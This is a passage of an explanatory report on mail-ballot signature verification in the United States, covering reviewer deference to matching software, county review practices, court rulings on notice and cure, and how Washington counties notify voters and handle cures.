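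*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the timing of an AI's advice affects human judgment. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty and received an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when it came first.

Evidence that people defer more to algorithms than to other people is mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 participants in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than they followed the same prediction from a human expert. This suggests that hiding a colleague's verdict from a reviewer is as important as hiding the algorithm's score.

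None of these experiments used ballot signatures, so they don show how much deference raises false rejections in an election, but they do support some inexpensive precautions. An office can have each reviewer record a decision before seeing the score or anyone else's opinion. It can also mix envelopes that passed the first check into the second reviewer's queue. If half the queue is made up of these envelopes, an envelope's presence there is much weaker evidence against it. Mixing takes staff time, but it also shows how often the second reviewer rejects signatures that passed the first check.

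### Who decides last

Jurisdictions differ in who makes the final decision. A Michigan state training specialist told the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project that temporary workers there may help compare signatures, but only the local clerk may finally declare a mismatch. In Detroit, however, an intermediate supervisor had that power. Elsewhere the decision goes to the head of the office or to a canvassing board.

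A senior official has authority and often more reference signatures to compare. But she sees the case after everyone below her has doubted it, when she is most tempted to defer to them. Showing her the signatures before the staff's recommendation would help her form her own judgment.

Deciding flagged cases in public lets outsiders scrutinise the decisions. Miami-Dade's board ruled on ballots at no fewer than 15 open meetings in 2020, and observers could object at any time. In Maricopa County, Arizona, observers had no right to challenge a signature decision. Open review also carries a risk of biased challenges. Will Janover and Tom Westphal, who studied California's procedures as law students at Stanford, reported that observers appeared to challenge ballots based partly on surname and party. Boards can reduce this risk by requiring objectors to point to specific differences in the handwriting.

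### How much practice varies

Janover and Westphal's work grew out of a Stanford project that produced the fullest account of review in any state. That account, *Signature Verification and Mail Ballots* (Arjon, Bloomgarden and colleagues, 2020), combined interviews with officials from 33 of California's 58 counties with rejection data for all 58 from 2004 to 2018. The 33 counties hold more than 80% of the state's population, according to an extract published by the National Vote at Home Institute.

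Counties differed in how they reviewed signatures. One large county told staff to follow general guidelines, while others had them examine particular elements of the signature. Only some presumed that the voter had signed. Training ranged from formal programmes to an invitation to ask if anything was unclear. Stanford Law School's *Your Vote, Your Signature* reports that whether officials rejected a signature, and how easily the voter could fix the problem, depended on where the voter lived.

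Nine of the 33 counties used software, and none let it decide a mismatch without human review. This is hard to reconcile with the increase in rejections that VentureBeat attributed to automated matching without human review, since both findings come from the same Stanford project. The counties behind that increase may have been outside the 33, or may have changed their practice before the 2019 interviews. Either way, the 74% figure is weaker evidence of what happens without human review than it first appears.

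California adopted the project's main recommendations as emergency regulations in September 2020 and put statewide standards into law a year later. Garrett Jensen, who worked on both the study and the bill, credits the regulations with much of a steep fall in the state's rejection rate in November 2020. The evidence for this is thin, because most of the ballots California rejected in the March 2020 primary had arrived late. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project also found that rejection rates fell between 2016 and 2020 in 20 of the 23 states with early figures, most of which had no such regulations.

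Enrijeta Shino and Daniel A. Smith's *Validating Vote-by-Mail Ballots* (2026), in *Political Research Quarterly*, also concludes that the validation process is highly subjective and differs widely between jurisdictions, according to Space Coast Daily's *New Research Highlights Challenges in Validating Vote-By-Mail Ballots* (2026). Its main example is Florida. The Washington State Auditor had already conceded that even experienced reviewers can reach different conclusions about a signature. Differences between counties are weaker evidence of subjectivity than differences between reviewers who see the same envelope, because counties also differ in their voters, reference files and cure efforts.

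### Maricopa County's stricter review

The effect of a change in review is hard to judge from the number of rejections, as Maricopa County's figures show. The county rejected 586 ballots for mismatched signatures in the 2020 presidential election and 1,798 in the 2022 midterm. Between the two elections, its new recorder, Stephen Richer, tightened the process, partly in response to criticism from fellow Republicans.

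Votebeat reports that under the new arrangements, everyone who reviews signatures takes an eight-hour forensics class, and temporary workers have two more days of training. The first reviewer typically compares the envelope with three signatures on file, up from one. Staff recheck 2% of the signatures reviewers approve. A manager who can see the voter's whole file decides whether to uphold each flag, and the county then contacts the voter. Richer also switched off the county's signature software after some Republicans objected to it, though he had said he would rather have machines do the review if possible.

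Votebeat attributes the rise mainly to a lower cure rate. Stricter review is an unlikely explanation, because first reviewers flagged just over 1% of signatures as mismatched in both elections. In 2020 the county flagged about 26,000 missing or mismatched signatures, and voters cured about 24,000. In 2022 it flagged about 18,500, and voters cured about 15,500. The uncured share doubled from about 8% to 16%. The county had five or six people contacting voters in 2022, compared with 40 at times in 2020.

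Curing may not explain the whole increase. By these rounded figures, uncured ballots rose by about half while rejections for mismatches tripled. The totals include missing signatures, so the mix of problems may have changed, or managers may have upheld more of the first reviewers' flags. The new procedures may also have had an effect even though the flag rate stayed steady, because three references should reduce wrong flags while a stricter attitude would increase them.

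Some of the rejections were correct. Votebeat wrote to all 1,798 voters and heard from 15. In two cases, a relative had signed the envelope at the voter's request or with their permission. Fifteen self-selected replies can't support an estimate, but they fit the earlier evidence that signatures by household members are a larger problem than fraud.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise government algorithms. He finds that research on human judgement gives little reason to think people can do what the policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the promise of a human check therefore makes a flawed system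 look safe, so agencies adopt software they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When the software fails, blame shifts to the front-line worker who approved the result and away from the managers who bought the system and the company that sold it.

In survey experiments on signature checks, *Signed, Sealed, Counted?* found that respondents blamed election officials more than algorithms for mistakes, though this depended on the type of error and the respondent's party. Respondents trusted automated and non-automated checks about equally.

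Washington's approval rules show how Green's second fault could arise in elections. The rules rely on manual review to prevent false rejections, but the approval process does not test whether manual review prevents them.

Critics could reply that removing the human reviewer would be worse, since even a reviewer who tends to defer to the software clears some of the genuine signatures it fails to match. Green can accept this because he does not propose letting algorithms decide alone. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both for public review before adopting the system.

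Another reply is that oversight can work, but only under good conditions. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four requirements: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate understanding of the case, self-control, and the right intentions. Signature reviewers usually have the power, but they may not understand a case adequately when they have five seconds and one reference signature, and fatigue weakens their self-control.

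The objection is also weaker against an accept-only system, because the reviewer makes the decision herself. It is strongest against a deferral system in an office that has never measured what its reviewers do with the envelopes they receive. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable in either case, and an election office could supply much of that evidence from records it already keeps.

### Signs of failing review

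The overturn rate is the share of first-stage flags that the second reviewer clears, and a rate near zero is the clearest warning that the second review isn't catching mistakes. In the example of a million ballots, the first reviewer flags 50,750, nearly all of them valid. An independent second reviewer would clear about 94% of these, and one whose decisions had a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's would clear about 47%. If the second reviewer clears almost none, either the first reviewer hardly ever makes a mistake or the second is repeating the first one's decisions. Cures help to show which, because if most of the flagged voters then confirm their signatures, the second review is adding very little.

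Time per case is easy to log, and the office should record it separately for acceptances and rejections. If the median for rejections is only a few seconds, reviewers are not usually comparing the envelope with several references or considering innocent explanations. The median is more useful than the average, which a few long discussions can inflate.

Large differences in how often reviewers flag envelopes are informative only if the office assigns envelopes at random. Otherwise one person may have received the worst scans. Even with random assignment, some variation is due to chance. If two reviewers each examine 5,000 envelopes and both flag 1% in the long run, each will flag about 50, give or take 7. Chance could easily explain counts of 45 and 58, but 50 and 150 almost certainly reflect different standards. The office can then have someone else re-examine the stricter reviewer's flags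 while voters still have time to cure, and check the more lenient reviewer's acceptances before workers separate those ballots from their envelopes.

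## What courts have required before a ballot is rejected

Even a well-organised review will wrongly flag some voters, and state law determines whether they find out in time to save their ballots. Since 2016, voters, political parties and civil rights groups have repeatedly asked courts to require notice and a chance to cure. The courts have disagreed with one another, partly because they use two different tests.

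### The two tests

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Judges usually decide how much process is due by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision about disability benefits. Smith (2020), in *Richardson v. Texas Secretary of State*, lists the factors they consider:

- the private interest at stake, here a person's vote
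- the risk that the current procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would require

This resembles an expected-cost comparison. Let *w* be the share of mismatch flags that are wrong, *k* the share of wrongly flagged voters who would cure if told, *R* the cost of a false rejection, and *s* the office's cost of notifying one voter and handling the reply. If no forger cures, a cure process is worth having when:

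*w* × *k* × *R* > *s*

If 80% of flags are wrong and half of the wrongly flagged voters would cure their ballots, each notice saves 0.4 of a valid vote on average. At $20 a notice, the state pays $50 for each vote saved, so it could refuse to send notices because of the expense only if it valued a vote at less than $50. The cost per vote saved does not depend on how many ballots are flagged, because the office's work and the number of votes saved both grow with that number.

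The legal test only partly resembles a cost comparison. A judge must first find that a vote counts as life, liberty or property, whereas a cost comparison applies to any loss. Judges then ask whether a safeguard seems inexpensive relative to the right it protects, but they don't put a price on a vote and seldom estimate *w* or *k*. They also set only a minimum, so a state may keep an adequate procedure even if another would lose fewer votes for the same money.

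Other judges use a test that the Supreme Court developed for election laws in *Anderson v. Celebrezze* (1983) and *Burdick v. Takushi* (1992). They weigh a rule's burden on voting against the state's reasons for the rule, and ask how far those reasons make the burden necessary. A rule that severely burdens voting must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The state's important interests are generally enough to justify a reasonable and nondiscriminatory rule.

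Appeals courts apply this Anderson-Burdick test differently. Rosenbaum (2019), in *Democratic Executive Committee of Florida v. Laurel M. Lee*, describes a sliding scale on which a heavier burden needs a stronger justification. Smith describes two tracks, one for severe burdens and one for reasonable ones, so how a judge classifies the burden largely decides the case.

Under Anderson-Burdick, a state seldom has to show how much fraud its rule prevents. In *Munro v. Socialist Workers Party* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a Washington law that kept minor-party candidates off the general election ballot unless they won 1% of the primary vote. The Court said that legislatures may act before damage occurs. Weighing a signature check's harms against its benefits, however, requires some estimate of how many forgeries it prevents.

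### Rulings that required a chance to respond

Between 2016 and 2020, trial judges ruled against at least six states that rejected ballots for mismatched signatures without first hearing from the voter. An appeals court suspended the order against Texas, and the table covers the other five states. The California case was in state court and the rest were in federal court.

| Case | State | What was wrong with the procedure | What the judge ordered |
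|---|---|---|---|
| *Florida Democratic Party v. Detzner* (2016) | Florida | Voters could cure a missing signature but not a mismatch | Let voters cure mismatches in the same way |
| *La Follette v. Padilla* (2018) | California | Officials rejected mismatches without telling the voter first | Give notice and a chance to respond before rejection |
| *Saucedo v. Gardner* (2018) | New Hampshire | Voters had no notice and no appeal | Stop rejecting ballots for mismatches |
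| *Martin v. Kemp* (2018) | Georgia | Voters could not contest a mismatch before rejection | Hold the ballots as provisional and let voters confirm their identity |
| *Frederick v. Lawson* (2020) | Indiana | Voters had no notice and no chance to cure | Stop rejecting ballots for mismatches without both |

The judges in New Hampshire, Georgia and Indiana applied *Mathews*. They gave the vote great weight, thought untrained officials were likely to make mistakes, and considered notice a modest expense. They also had to explain why due process covers mail voting, since the federal constitution does not require states to offer it. Smith traces their answer to a 1990 Arizona decision, *Raetzel v. Parks/Bellemont Absentee Election Board*. The judge called absentee voting a privilege and a convenience, but held that once a state grants the privilege, it must use fair procedures before withdrawing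 it.

The New Hampshire ruling went furthest because the judge stopped the signature comparison instead of adding a cure process. Local election moderators had compared the signature on the voter's affidavit with the one on the ballot application, without training or standards. One plaintiff, Mary Saucedo, was a legally blind woman in her nineties whose husband helped her with the paperwork.

The 2016 order in Florida was easier to carry out because the state already let voters who had forgotten to sign correct the omission. In *Democratic Exec. Comm. of Fla. v. Detzner*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida extended that process to mismatched signatures. The existing process made it hard for the state to argue that cure was impractical. Oddly, before the order, voters who had forgotten to sign could fix their mistake, but voters who had signed correctly and were rejected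 for a mismatch had no way to respond.

Most of these rulings led to lasting changes. California's legislature wrote notice and cure into law within months, and the appeal in the Georgia case was dismissed in December 2018. By November 2020, California, Florida, Georgia and Indiana all had a cure process, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project.

### Florida's early deadline

Florida's legislature responded to the 2016 order by letting voters cure a mismatch with an affidavit and identification, but only until 5 p.m. on the day before the election. Ballots could arrive until 7 p.m. on election day, and counties did not have to start examining them until noon the day after. A voter could meet the published deadline and still learn of a mismatch too late to cure it. Former congressman Patrick Murphy used the same signature that had passed in the 2018 primary, but his county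 rejected his ballot on election day.

The state Democratic Party's executive committee and Senator Bill Nelson's campaign sued during the count, asking the judge to order counties to count every ballot they had rejected for a signature mismatch. He refused but gave voters who had received late notice two days to prove their identity. The National Republican Senatorial Committee asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, to suspend the order. The court declined by two votes to one.

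Rosenbaum, who wrote for the majority, applied the Anderson-Burdick test and found a serious burden on voting for two reasons. Florida had no uniform standards and required no formal training, so a voter's chances of having a ballot accepted depended on the county. Even expert reviewers would also reject some genuine signatures, because posture, pen, writing surface and health all affect how a person signs.

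She then found that the state's interest in preventing fraud did not justify the early deadline, because a voter who proves their identity has not committed the fraud that the check targets. Orderly administration did not justify it either, because counties had rejected about 4,000 ballots for mismatches and only some of those voters had received late notice, while the state had handled more than 9 million votes in 2016. The state also cited public confidence, but she thought that discarding the ballots of people who had met the published deadline would damage it.

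Judge Gerald Tjoflat dissented. FlaglerLive reported his argument that anyone who returned a ballot at the last minute accepted the risk of rejection. He also objected that the order changed the rules during the contest. His argument about risk is fair for voters who returned their ballots late, but a county could also leave an early ballot unexamined until the cure deadline had passed.

Rosenbaum was deciding only whether to suspend the order during the appeal, so her opinion is more a prediction of the outcome than a final judgement. In February 2020 the Eleventh Circuit refused a Republican request to vacate the ruling, according to Ballot Access News' *Eleventh Circuit Denies Republican Request to Vacate a Favorable Ruling*. The court reasoned that such opinions are tentative and do not bind judges in later cases. By then, Florida had moved its cure deadline to two days after the election.

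### The Texas case

Texas offered mail voters less protection than Florida. In 2020 local boards compared the signature on the envelope with the one on the voter's ballot application, and could also consult other signatures from the previous six years. A board that rejected a ballot had until ten days after the election to notify the voter, who had no right to challenge the decision. Officials rejected about 5,000 ballots for mismatches in the 2016 and 2018 elections.

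In September 2020 a federal trial judge applied *Mathews* and found the system unconstitutional. He ordered the Secretary of State to have local officials adopt new notice and cure procedures or stop rejecting ballots for mismatches. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, suspended that order on October 19, about two weeks before the election.

Smith, who wrote the court's opinion, doubted that due process applied. He agreed that voting is a fundamental right but said the plaintiffs had not shown that it is a "liberty" interest, which due process would protect. He was even more doubtful about voting by mail, which Texas allows only some voters to do. He also rejected the reasoning in *Raetzel*. That reasoning resembles a Supreme Court ruling that a state cannot suspend pupils from its schools without fair procedures, but the ruling relied partly on a property interest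 in education. On Smith's view, a judge would not consider how often officials reject valid ballots.

Even if due process did apply, Smith thought Anderson-Burdick was the right test. He feared that judges using *Mathews* would give the right to vote so much weight that they would design election systems themselves, which is the legislature's job. His worry about judicial power is reasonable, but switching tests also means that courts no longer ask whether a simple safeguard would prevent many errors. The trial judge had asked Texas to explain how rejecting ballots without a chance to cure served its interest in preventing fraud. Smith replied that a state must answer such a question only when the burden on voting is severe.

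He did not consider the burden severe, because he measured it across all voters, not just the few whose ballots officials reject. He relied on *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* (2008), in which the Supreme Court upheld Indiana's photo identification law even though some people would find it hard to obtain an identity card. Providing a signature is easier than obtaining a card. Texas also let a witness sign for people who could not sign themselves, and anyone worried about their handwriting could vote in person if they were able to.

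The comparison with Indiana is weaker for a voter whose genuine signature is rejected. People generally know whether they have an identity card, and Indiana let those without one cast a provisional ballot and complete an affidavit within ten days. A Texan with a genuine signature had no reason to expect a problem and might not hear of the rejection until voting had ended. Smith correctly answered that the Supreme Court had never said Indiana's law would be invalid without the provisional ballot, but that does not remove the difference between the two states.

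The two appeals courts also drew opposite conclusions from the small number of rejections. Smith took it as a sign that the burden on voters was light, and Rosenbaum as a sign that a cure process would burden the state little. In the cost comparison above, having few rejections reduces the benefit and the burden of a cure process in the same proportion, so it does not affect the result. A judge who considers it on only one side will underestimate either the benefit or the burden.

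Judge Patrick Higginbotham agreed to suspend the order, but only because voting was already under way. He called the panel's opinion "a writing in water" because it would not bind the judges who later heard the full appeal. Those judges did not decide the constitutional question. *Richardson v. Flores* (Duncan, 2022) held that the plaintiffs had sued the wrong official, because local boards check signatures in Texas and the Secretary of State only advises them. The state's sovereign immunity, its general protection from lawsuits, therefore barred the order. Higginbotham dissented, pointing out that Texas law designates the Secretary as its chief election officer and requires her to keep election practice uniform. While the appeal was pending, Texas passed a law that lets voters correct signature defects.

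### Tennessee and the right to sue

In October 2020, a divided Sixth Circuit panel held in *Memphis A. Philip Randolph Institute v. Hargett* (Gibbons, 2020) that the plaintiffs had not shown standing, the personal stake a federal court requires before it will hear a case. The court therefore did not reach the merits of Tennessee's procedure.

Tennessee had some safeguards. Officials watched a training video from Oregon, presumed that signatures were valid, and were supposed to reject a ballot only if three of them agreed. They then had to notify the voter immediately. The voter could not cure the rejected ballot, but could send another or cast a provisional one before the polls closed. Anyone whose ballot arrived on the last day was too late to do either.

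The state rejected about 0.03% of absentee ballots for mismatches in 2016 and 0.09% in 2018. Gibbons held that future harm was too speculative because the plaintiffs had to assume both that officials would reject some ballots and that some of those rejections would be mistakes. She relied on *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), in which a man whom police had put in an illegal chokehold was denied an order against the practice because he had not shown that officers always used the hold or that the city had ordered or authorised it.

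This reasoning makes a rare error hard to challenge before an election. If 0.09% of ballots fail the check and 80% of those failures are wrong, each voter has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of a false rejection. No voter can predict being wrongly rejected, but a group with 10,000 members who vote by mail should expect about seven false rejections. Gibbons cited the low rejection rates as a reason for doubt, and Tennessee argued that no one had proved the rejections wrong. The state had one clear success, a 2018 ballot in the name of a voter who had already died.

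Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented, calling the result the "passive sanctioning of disenfranchisement", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *A. Phillip Randolph Institute v. Hargett*. The trial judge had ruled against the plaintiffs on broader grounds, holding that procedural due process does not protect voting and that the state's interest justified the burden. The plaintiffs dropped their remaining claims in July 2021, so the courts never made a final ruling on the signature check.

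### Missing signatures in Arizona

*Arizona Democratic Party v. Hobbs* was about unsigned envelopes. Arizona gave voters up to five business days after an election to resolve a mismatch, but required them to supply a missing signature before the polls closed. A federal trial judge ordered the state to allow the same extra time for both. The Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, suspended the order in October 2020 and overturned it in December 2021. It applied the Anderson-Burdick test, even to the due process claim, and found that the state's interest in limiting officials' work after the election justified the deadline's minimal burden on voters.

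A voter can avoid that burden by remembering to sign, but a voter who signed and whose signature was judged not to match could have done nothing differently. The ruling is therefore weak support for denying voters a chance to cure a mismatch.

An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Lemons v. Bradbury* (2008), is closer on its facts. Oregon did not notify people when it rejected their signatures on a petition, and the court called the burden on them minimal. Smith treated the decision as support for Texas. Rosenbaum thought it had little bearing on Florida, because Florida already had a cure process and would not have to build one in a hurry. The loss in *Lemons* was also smaller, since a petition can succeed without any one person's signature, while a voter whose ballot is rejected has no say in the election.

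### Washington upholds the check itself

Vet Voice Foundation, a veterans' group, joined other organisations and individual voters in asking Washington's Supreme Court to end signature verification entirely. They argued that the check discards lawful votes, and relied only on the state constitution. The court unanimously rejected the claim in March 2025, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Washington Supreme Court Upholds Signature Verification Process in Vet Voice v. Hobbs*.

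In *Vet Voice Foundation v. Hobbs*, González (2025) reports that between 2016 and 2022 the signature check disqualified more than 170,000 uncured ballots out of over 37 million, or about 0.5%. Two of the plaintiffs said officials had refused their attempts to cure. Julie Wise, a defendant who ran elections in King County, had once failed the check herself but was able to cure her ballot.

The trial judge had adopted the Anderson-Burdick test and wanted more evidence before applying it. The Supreme Court declined to adopt the test, citing complaints that it is vague. It assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the check. Strict scrutiny is the most demanding standard and requires a state to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

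The court accepted sworn statements from election officials that signature checks stop many invalid ballots, and did not ask the state for a study showing that the checks prevent fraud. It also found faults in the alternatives. Some voters have no identity card, others would worry about identity theft if they had to write a licence number on the envelope, and many have no fingerprints on file. So the ruling establishes that signature checks are lawful but adds little to the evidence on how much fraud they stop.

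The plaintiffs pointed to Vermont, which apparently does little signature checking and referred only seven possible fraud cases to prosecutors after an election with 370,968 votes. González replied that prosecutions are a poor measure of fraud because prosecutors have discretion and other priorities. Washington's record partly supports this view. King County's prosecutor charged none of the more than 100 people referred to him for suspected fraud in 2017, 2020 and 2022. Pierce County prosecuted several people over the 2020 election, most of whom had cast the ballot of a spouse or relative who had recently died. But a decision not to charge may also mean that no crime took place, so these figures don't measure the true rate of fraud.

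The outcome depended heavily on the kind of challenge. Vet Voice challenged the statute "on its face", so the judges examined what the law says, not how counties apply it. The statute does not require anyone to reject a valid ballot, and the state had recently made cure easier. González called the loss of tens of thousands of votes each election a significant constitutional concern, and said that voters could still challenge how particular places use the signature check. In the 2020 general election, rejection rates ranged from 0.04% in Columbia County to 1.5% in Franklin County, almost 40 times as high. The court left open whether differences like that could support a claim. A separate suit over unequal rejections in Washington ended in a settlement on reviewer training.

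The holding covers signature verification "at least when coupled with the increasingly expansive cure system", so it offers little support to a state that compares signatures without giving voters a chance to respond.

### Kansas and Pennsylvania

In 2024, the Kansas Supreme Court decided part of a similar case, *League of Women Voters of Kansas v. Schwab*. It held that the legislature may require signature verification as proof that a person is entitled to vote, and it sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the procedure satisfies due process and equal protection. At that later stage, in 2025, the Secretary of State argued that Kansas rejects very few ballots for mismatches.

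Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in October 2020 that counties may not reject a mail ballot based on signature comparison alone, because the state's election code did not authorise it. The ruling protects voters with unusual handwriting more fully than a cure process would, but the legislature could reverse it by changing the law.

The same court had refused a month earlier to require counties to let voters fix defective ballots. In September 2025 it required counties only to tell voters about a disqualifying error, so that they can contest the decision or cast a provisional ballot. This ruling matters mainly for missing signatures, dates and secrecy envelopes, since Pennsylvania does not reject ballots for signature mismatches.

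### What is settled and what is not

Judges on both sides accept that a state may try to confirm who sent a mail ballot and that it need not prove past fraud first. None of the appeals courts discussed here has struck down signature comparison itself. None has set a maximum false rejection rate either, so these rulings don't give election offices a threshold. The disputes are mostly about what must happen after a signature fails.

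| Question | Answer that helps voters | Answer that helps states |
|---|---|---|
| Does due process protect a mail vote? | Yes, according to the trial judges in New Hampshire, Georgia and Indiana | Probably not, according to the Fifth Circuit |
| Whose burden counts? | Eleventh Circuit: the voters whom the rule may disenfranchise | Fifth Circuit: voters as a whole |
| Is it a serious burden to have no usable cure? | Eleventh Circuit: yes | Fifth Circuit: no |
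| Can voters sue before an election over likely errors? | Eleventh and Fifth Circuits: both considered the merits of such suits | Sixth Circuit: not on predictions from past rejection rates |

Washington's court leaned towards the Eleventh Circuit's view of whose burden counts. González wrote that a law does not survive merely because it leaves some people unaffected, and that courts should focus on the group it restricts.

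The disagreement is less firm than it appears in the table, because the Florida, Texas and Tennessee opinions all dealt with temporary orders. Timing also influenced the results. Higginbotham cited the Supreme Court's repeated advice that federal judges should not change election rules shortly before a vote, but plaintiffs often sue then, when the harm is easiest to show.

Legislatures and election officials have decided more of what must happen before a ballot is rejected than judges have. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project counted 29 states, plus Washington, D.C., with a cure process in November 2020, although a few were temporary measures for the pandemic. Louisiana renewed its temporary process for the general election after voters sued, without waiting for a ruling. The League of Women Voters' more recent count of 35 states suggests that more states have since adopted a cure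 process. In most of the country, a voter's right to notice now comes from a state statute, which a later legislature can repeal.

### How far the rulings reach software

None of these decisions depended on the use of signature-matching software. The judges in Florida, Texas, Tennessee and Washington wrote about people comparing signatures, and the Nevada challenge to Clark County's machine failed for lack of proof and standing. The courts' reasoning still suggests how a court might treat a system that rejects signatures automatically.

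Under *Mathews*, a judge would need to know the software's false rejection rate and how many of its errors a human reviewer would catch. Vendors publish neither figure. A county without these figures would have trouble showing that the risk of error is low, while it would be fairly easy to argue that human review and cure are valuable.

Software would fix only some of the problems Rosenbaum identified in Florida. A single statewide setting would reduce the differences between counties, but not those caused by poor scans or old reference signatures. Each person's handwriting would also continue to vary naturally, so voters would still need a way to cure. But a court that follows Smith's reasoning, and sees no severe burden in losing a vote without a chance to cure, may not care whether a person or a program compared the signatures.

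Software could also make it easier for voters to establish standing to sue. The Sixth Circuit treated mistakes in Tennessee as unpredictable human errors that no policy required. A program with a fixed threshold gives the same pair of images the same score each time, so a voter whose signature it has already rejected could show a more definite risk of another rejection. Officials also choose the threshold, which brings the case closer to what *Lyons* requires. In Washington the Secretary of State prescribes it, so a plaintiff there could show a more direct role in enforcement than the Fifth Circuit found in Texas, where the Secretary only gave advice. No court has ruled on these arguments, and they would be much weaker against software that is allowed to accept signatures but not reject them.

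## Running a notice and cure process that works

Where voters have a right to notice and cure, states and counties still have to choose when to send the notice, which channels to use, how to word it, what proof to accept, when to set the deadline, and what to do if the voter never replies. These choices affect how many voters get their ballots counted. Washington State's records show how one set of choices worked over ten elections.

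### Flags and cures in Washington

Allard and colleagues, at the University of Washington, followed individual ballots through the August primaries and November general elections of 2020 to 2024. Counties received 23,912,357 ballots and flagged 376,138 of them, or 1.6%, for a missing or mismatched signature. About three-quarters of the flags were for mismatches. The researchers reported a cure rate of about 60%, but their separate figures for metropolitan and non-metropolitan counties imply about 58%.

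That rate includes both ballots that staff accepted on second review, which required nothing from the voter, and ballots that voters cured after a notice. The county figures imply that staff accepted about 15% of flagged ballots on second review and that voters cured about 43%. The other 42% stayed uncured.

| General election | Ballots flagged | Accepted on second review | Cured after notice | Total cured | Cured after notice, as a share of ballots staff had not accepted |
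|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 71,534 | 11.5% | 49.0% | 60.5% | 55% |
| 2021 | 27,204 | 19.3% | 41.8% | 61.9% | 52% |
| 2022 | 63,738 | 15.3% | 40.0% | 55.2% | 47% |
| 2023 | 26,032 | 21.9% | 42.6% | 64.4% | 55% |
| 2024 | 60,756 | 10.0% | 39.0% | 49.0% | 43% |

The last column is the best guide to how well the notices worked, because it leaves out voters who never had to reply. (The published parts for 2021 add up to 61.1%, slightly less than the published total.)

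The total cure rate fell by 11.5 percentage points between the 2020 and 2024 general elections, and cures after notice account for 10 of those points. If voters had cured the same share after notice in 2024 as in 2020, about 6,100 more ballots would have counted. Allard and colleagues don't explain the fall, and its cause has not been established.

The cause is more likely to be something particular to November elections, such as later returns or less outreach by campaigns, than a change in the mix of problems or a general decline in voters' willingness to cure. The mix changed little, with mismatches making up 84% of flags in 2020 and 79% in 2024. In the August primaries, the share cured after notice rose from 44.7% to 48.2% over the same period, and the total cure rate rose from 55.1% to 67.1%.

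### When the notice goes out

An earlier study by the same group, *Understanding Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2023), found that counties sent 46.2% of their notices for the 2020 general election after 5 p.m. on the Friday before election day. In 2022 the figure was 66.8%. Many of the voters notified that late would have received the letter only after the likely winners were known.

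Some voters told the researchers that they did not cure their ballots for this reason. One said that curing the ballot "would not have changed any of the outcomes" and was a hassle. County officials had noticed the same reluctance. The share of voters who cured after a notice also fell between 2020 and 2022, which is consistent with late notices discouraging people. But 2020 had a presidential race and a pandemic, and people who vote early may be more willing to complete a form regardless of when the notice arrives. The timing figures also stop in 2022, so they can't explain the further fall in 2024.

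Flagged ballots tend to arrive late. In 2020, about a quarter of all Washington ballots reached the counties after that Friday afternoon, compared with 55.3% of flagged ones. Late voters are therefore more likely to need a cure and have less time for it. A county can give them more time by checking envelopes on the day they arrive. Washington counties generally mail the notice within a day of flagging a ballot, so any longer delay probably occurs before the flag or in the post. On Maui, Joshua Kamalo returned his ballot two weeks before the 2024 election and received the county's letter a week later, according to McAvoy and Alexander.

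### Channels and wording

Washington law requires a mailed notice, and a phone call if the ballot is still uncured three days before the county certifies the result. The 2023 study by Allard and colleagues includes interviews with staff from 30 of the state's 39 counties. About two-thirds of those counties also email voters whose email addresses they have, and a few send text messages. Some counties try every channel within 24 hours, while others spread their attempts over several days. Since 2023, voters have also been able to sign up for text alerts about their ballot's status.

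Using several channels is sensible because each misses some people. When the researchers mailed survey invitations to 3,000 voters, 137 letters, or nearly 5%, came back undeliverable. A county that relies on letters alone would miss such voters. The researchers also cite a 2013 memo by Flaxman, Hyacinthe, Lawson and Peters, who found that cure works best when voters can respond by email, by post or in person.

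Voters in non-metropolitan counties cured 53.5% of their flagged ballots after a notice, compared with 42.0% in metropolitan counties. Staff in small counties may have more time for each voter, but voters there also tend to be older, and older people cure more often everywhere.

The wording matters too. One voter said the letter looked so serious that it "kinda spooked me", and another, whose first language was not English, struggled with a notice written only in English. Few of the voters interviewed knew that the county had probably compared their signature with the one on their driver's licence. One had signed that licence at sixteen. A good notice would therefore explain in plain language, and in the voter's own language where possible:

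- that the ballot has not yet counted, and that nobody is accusing the voter of fraud
- whether the signature was missing or did not match, and where the signature on file came from
- each way to fix the problem, with the deadline as a date and time
- a phone number and web address for help

County websites should carry the same instructions. In the summer of 2022, many Washington county sites had no easily accessible information about curing a ballot.

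None of these findings on timing, channels or wording is causal. The 2023 study lists the effect of notice timing and method as still untested, and a county could test it without denying anyone help. If staff can't phone everybody on the first day, for example, they could call voters in random order and compare the cure rates of those called early and late. With about 1,600 voters in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference between cure rates of 45% and 50%. Washington had roughly 55,000 flagged ballots that needed a voter's reply in November 2024, so the state could run several such tests in one election.

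### What counts as proof

Voters using Washington's cure form sign again, and staff compare the new signature with the one on the envelope. This works for someone who forgot to sign or was in a hurry, but it is a poor test for someone whose signature naturally varies, because they must pass the same kind of check they just failed.

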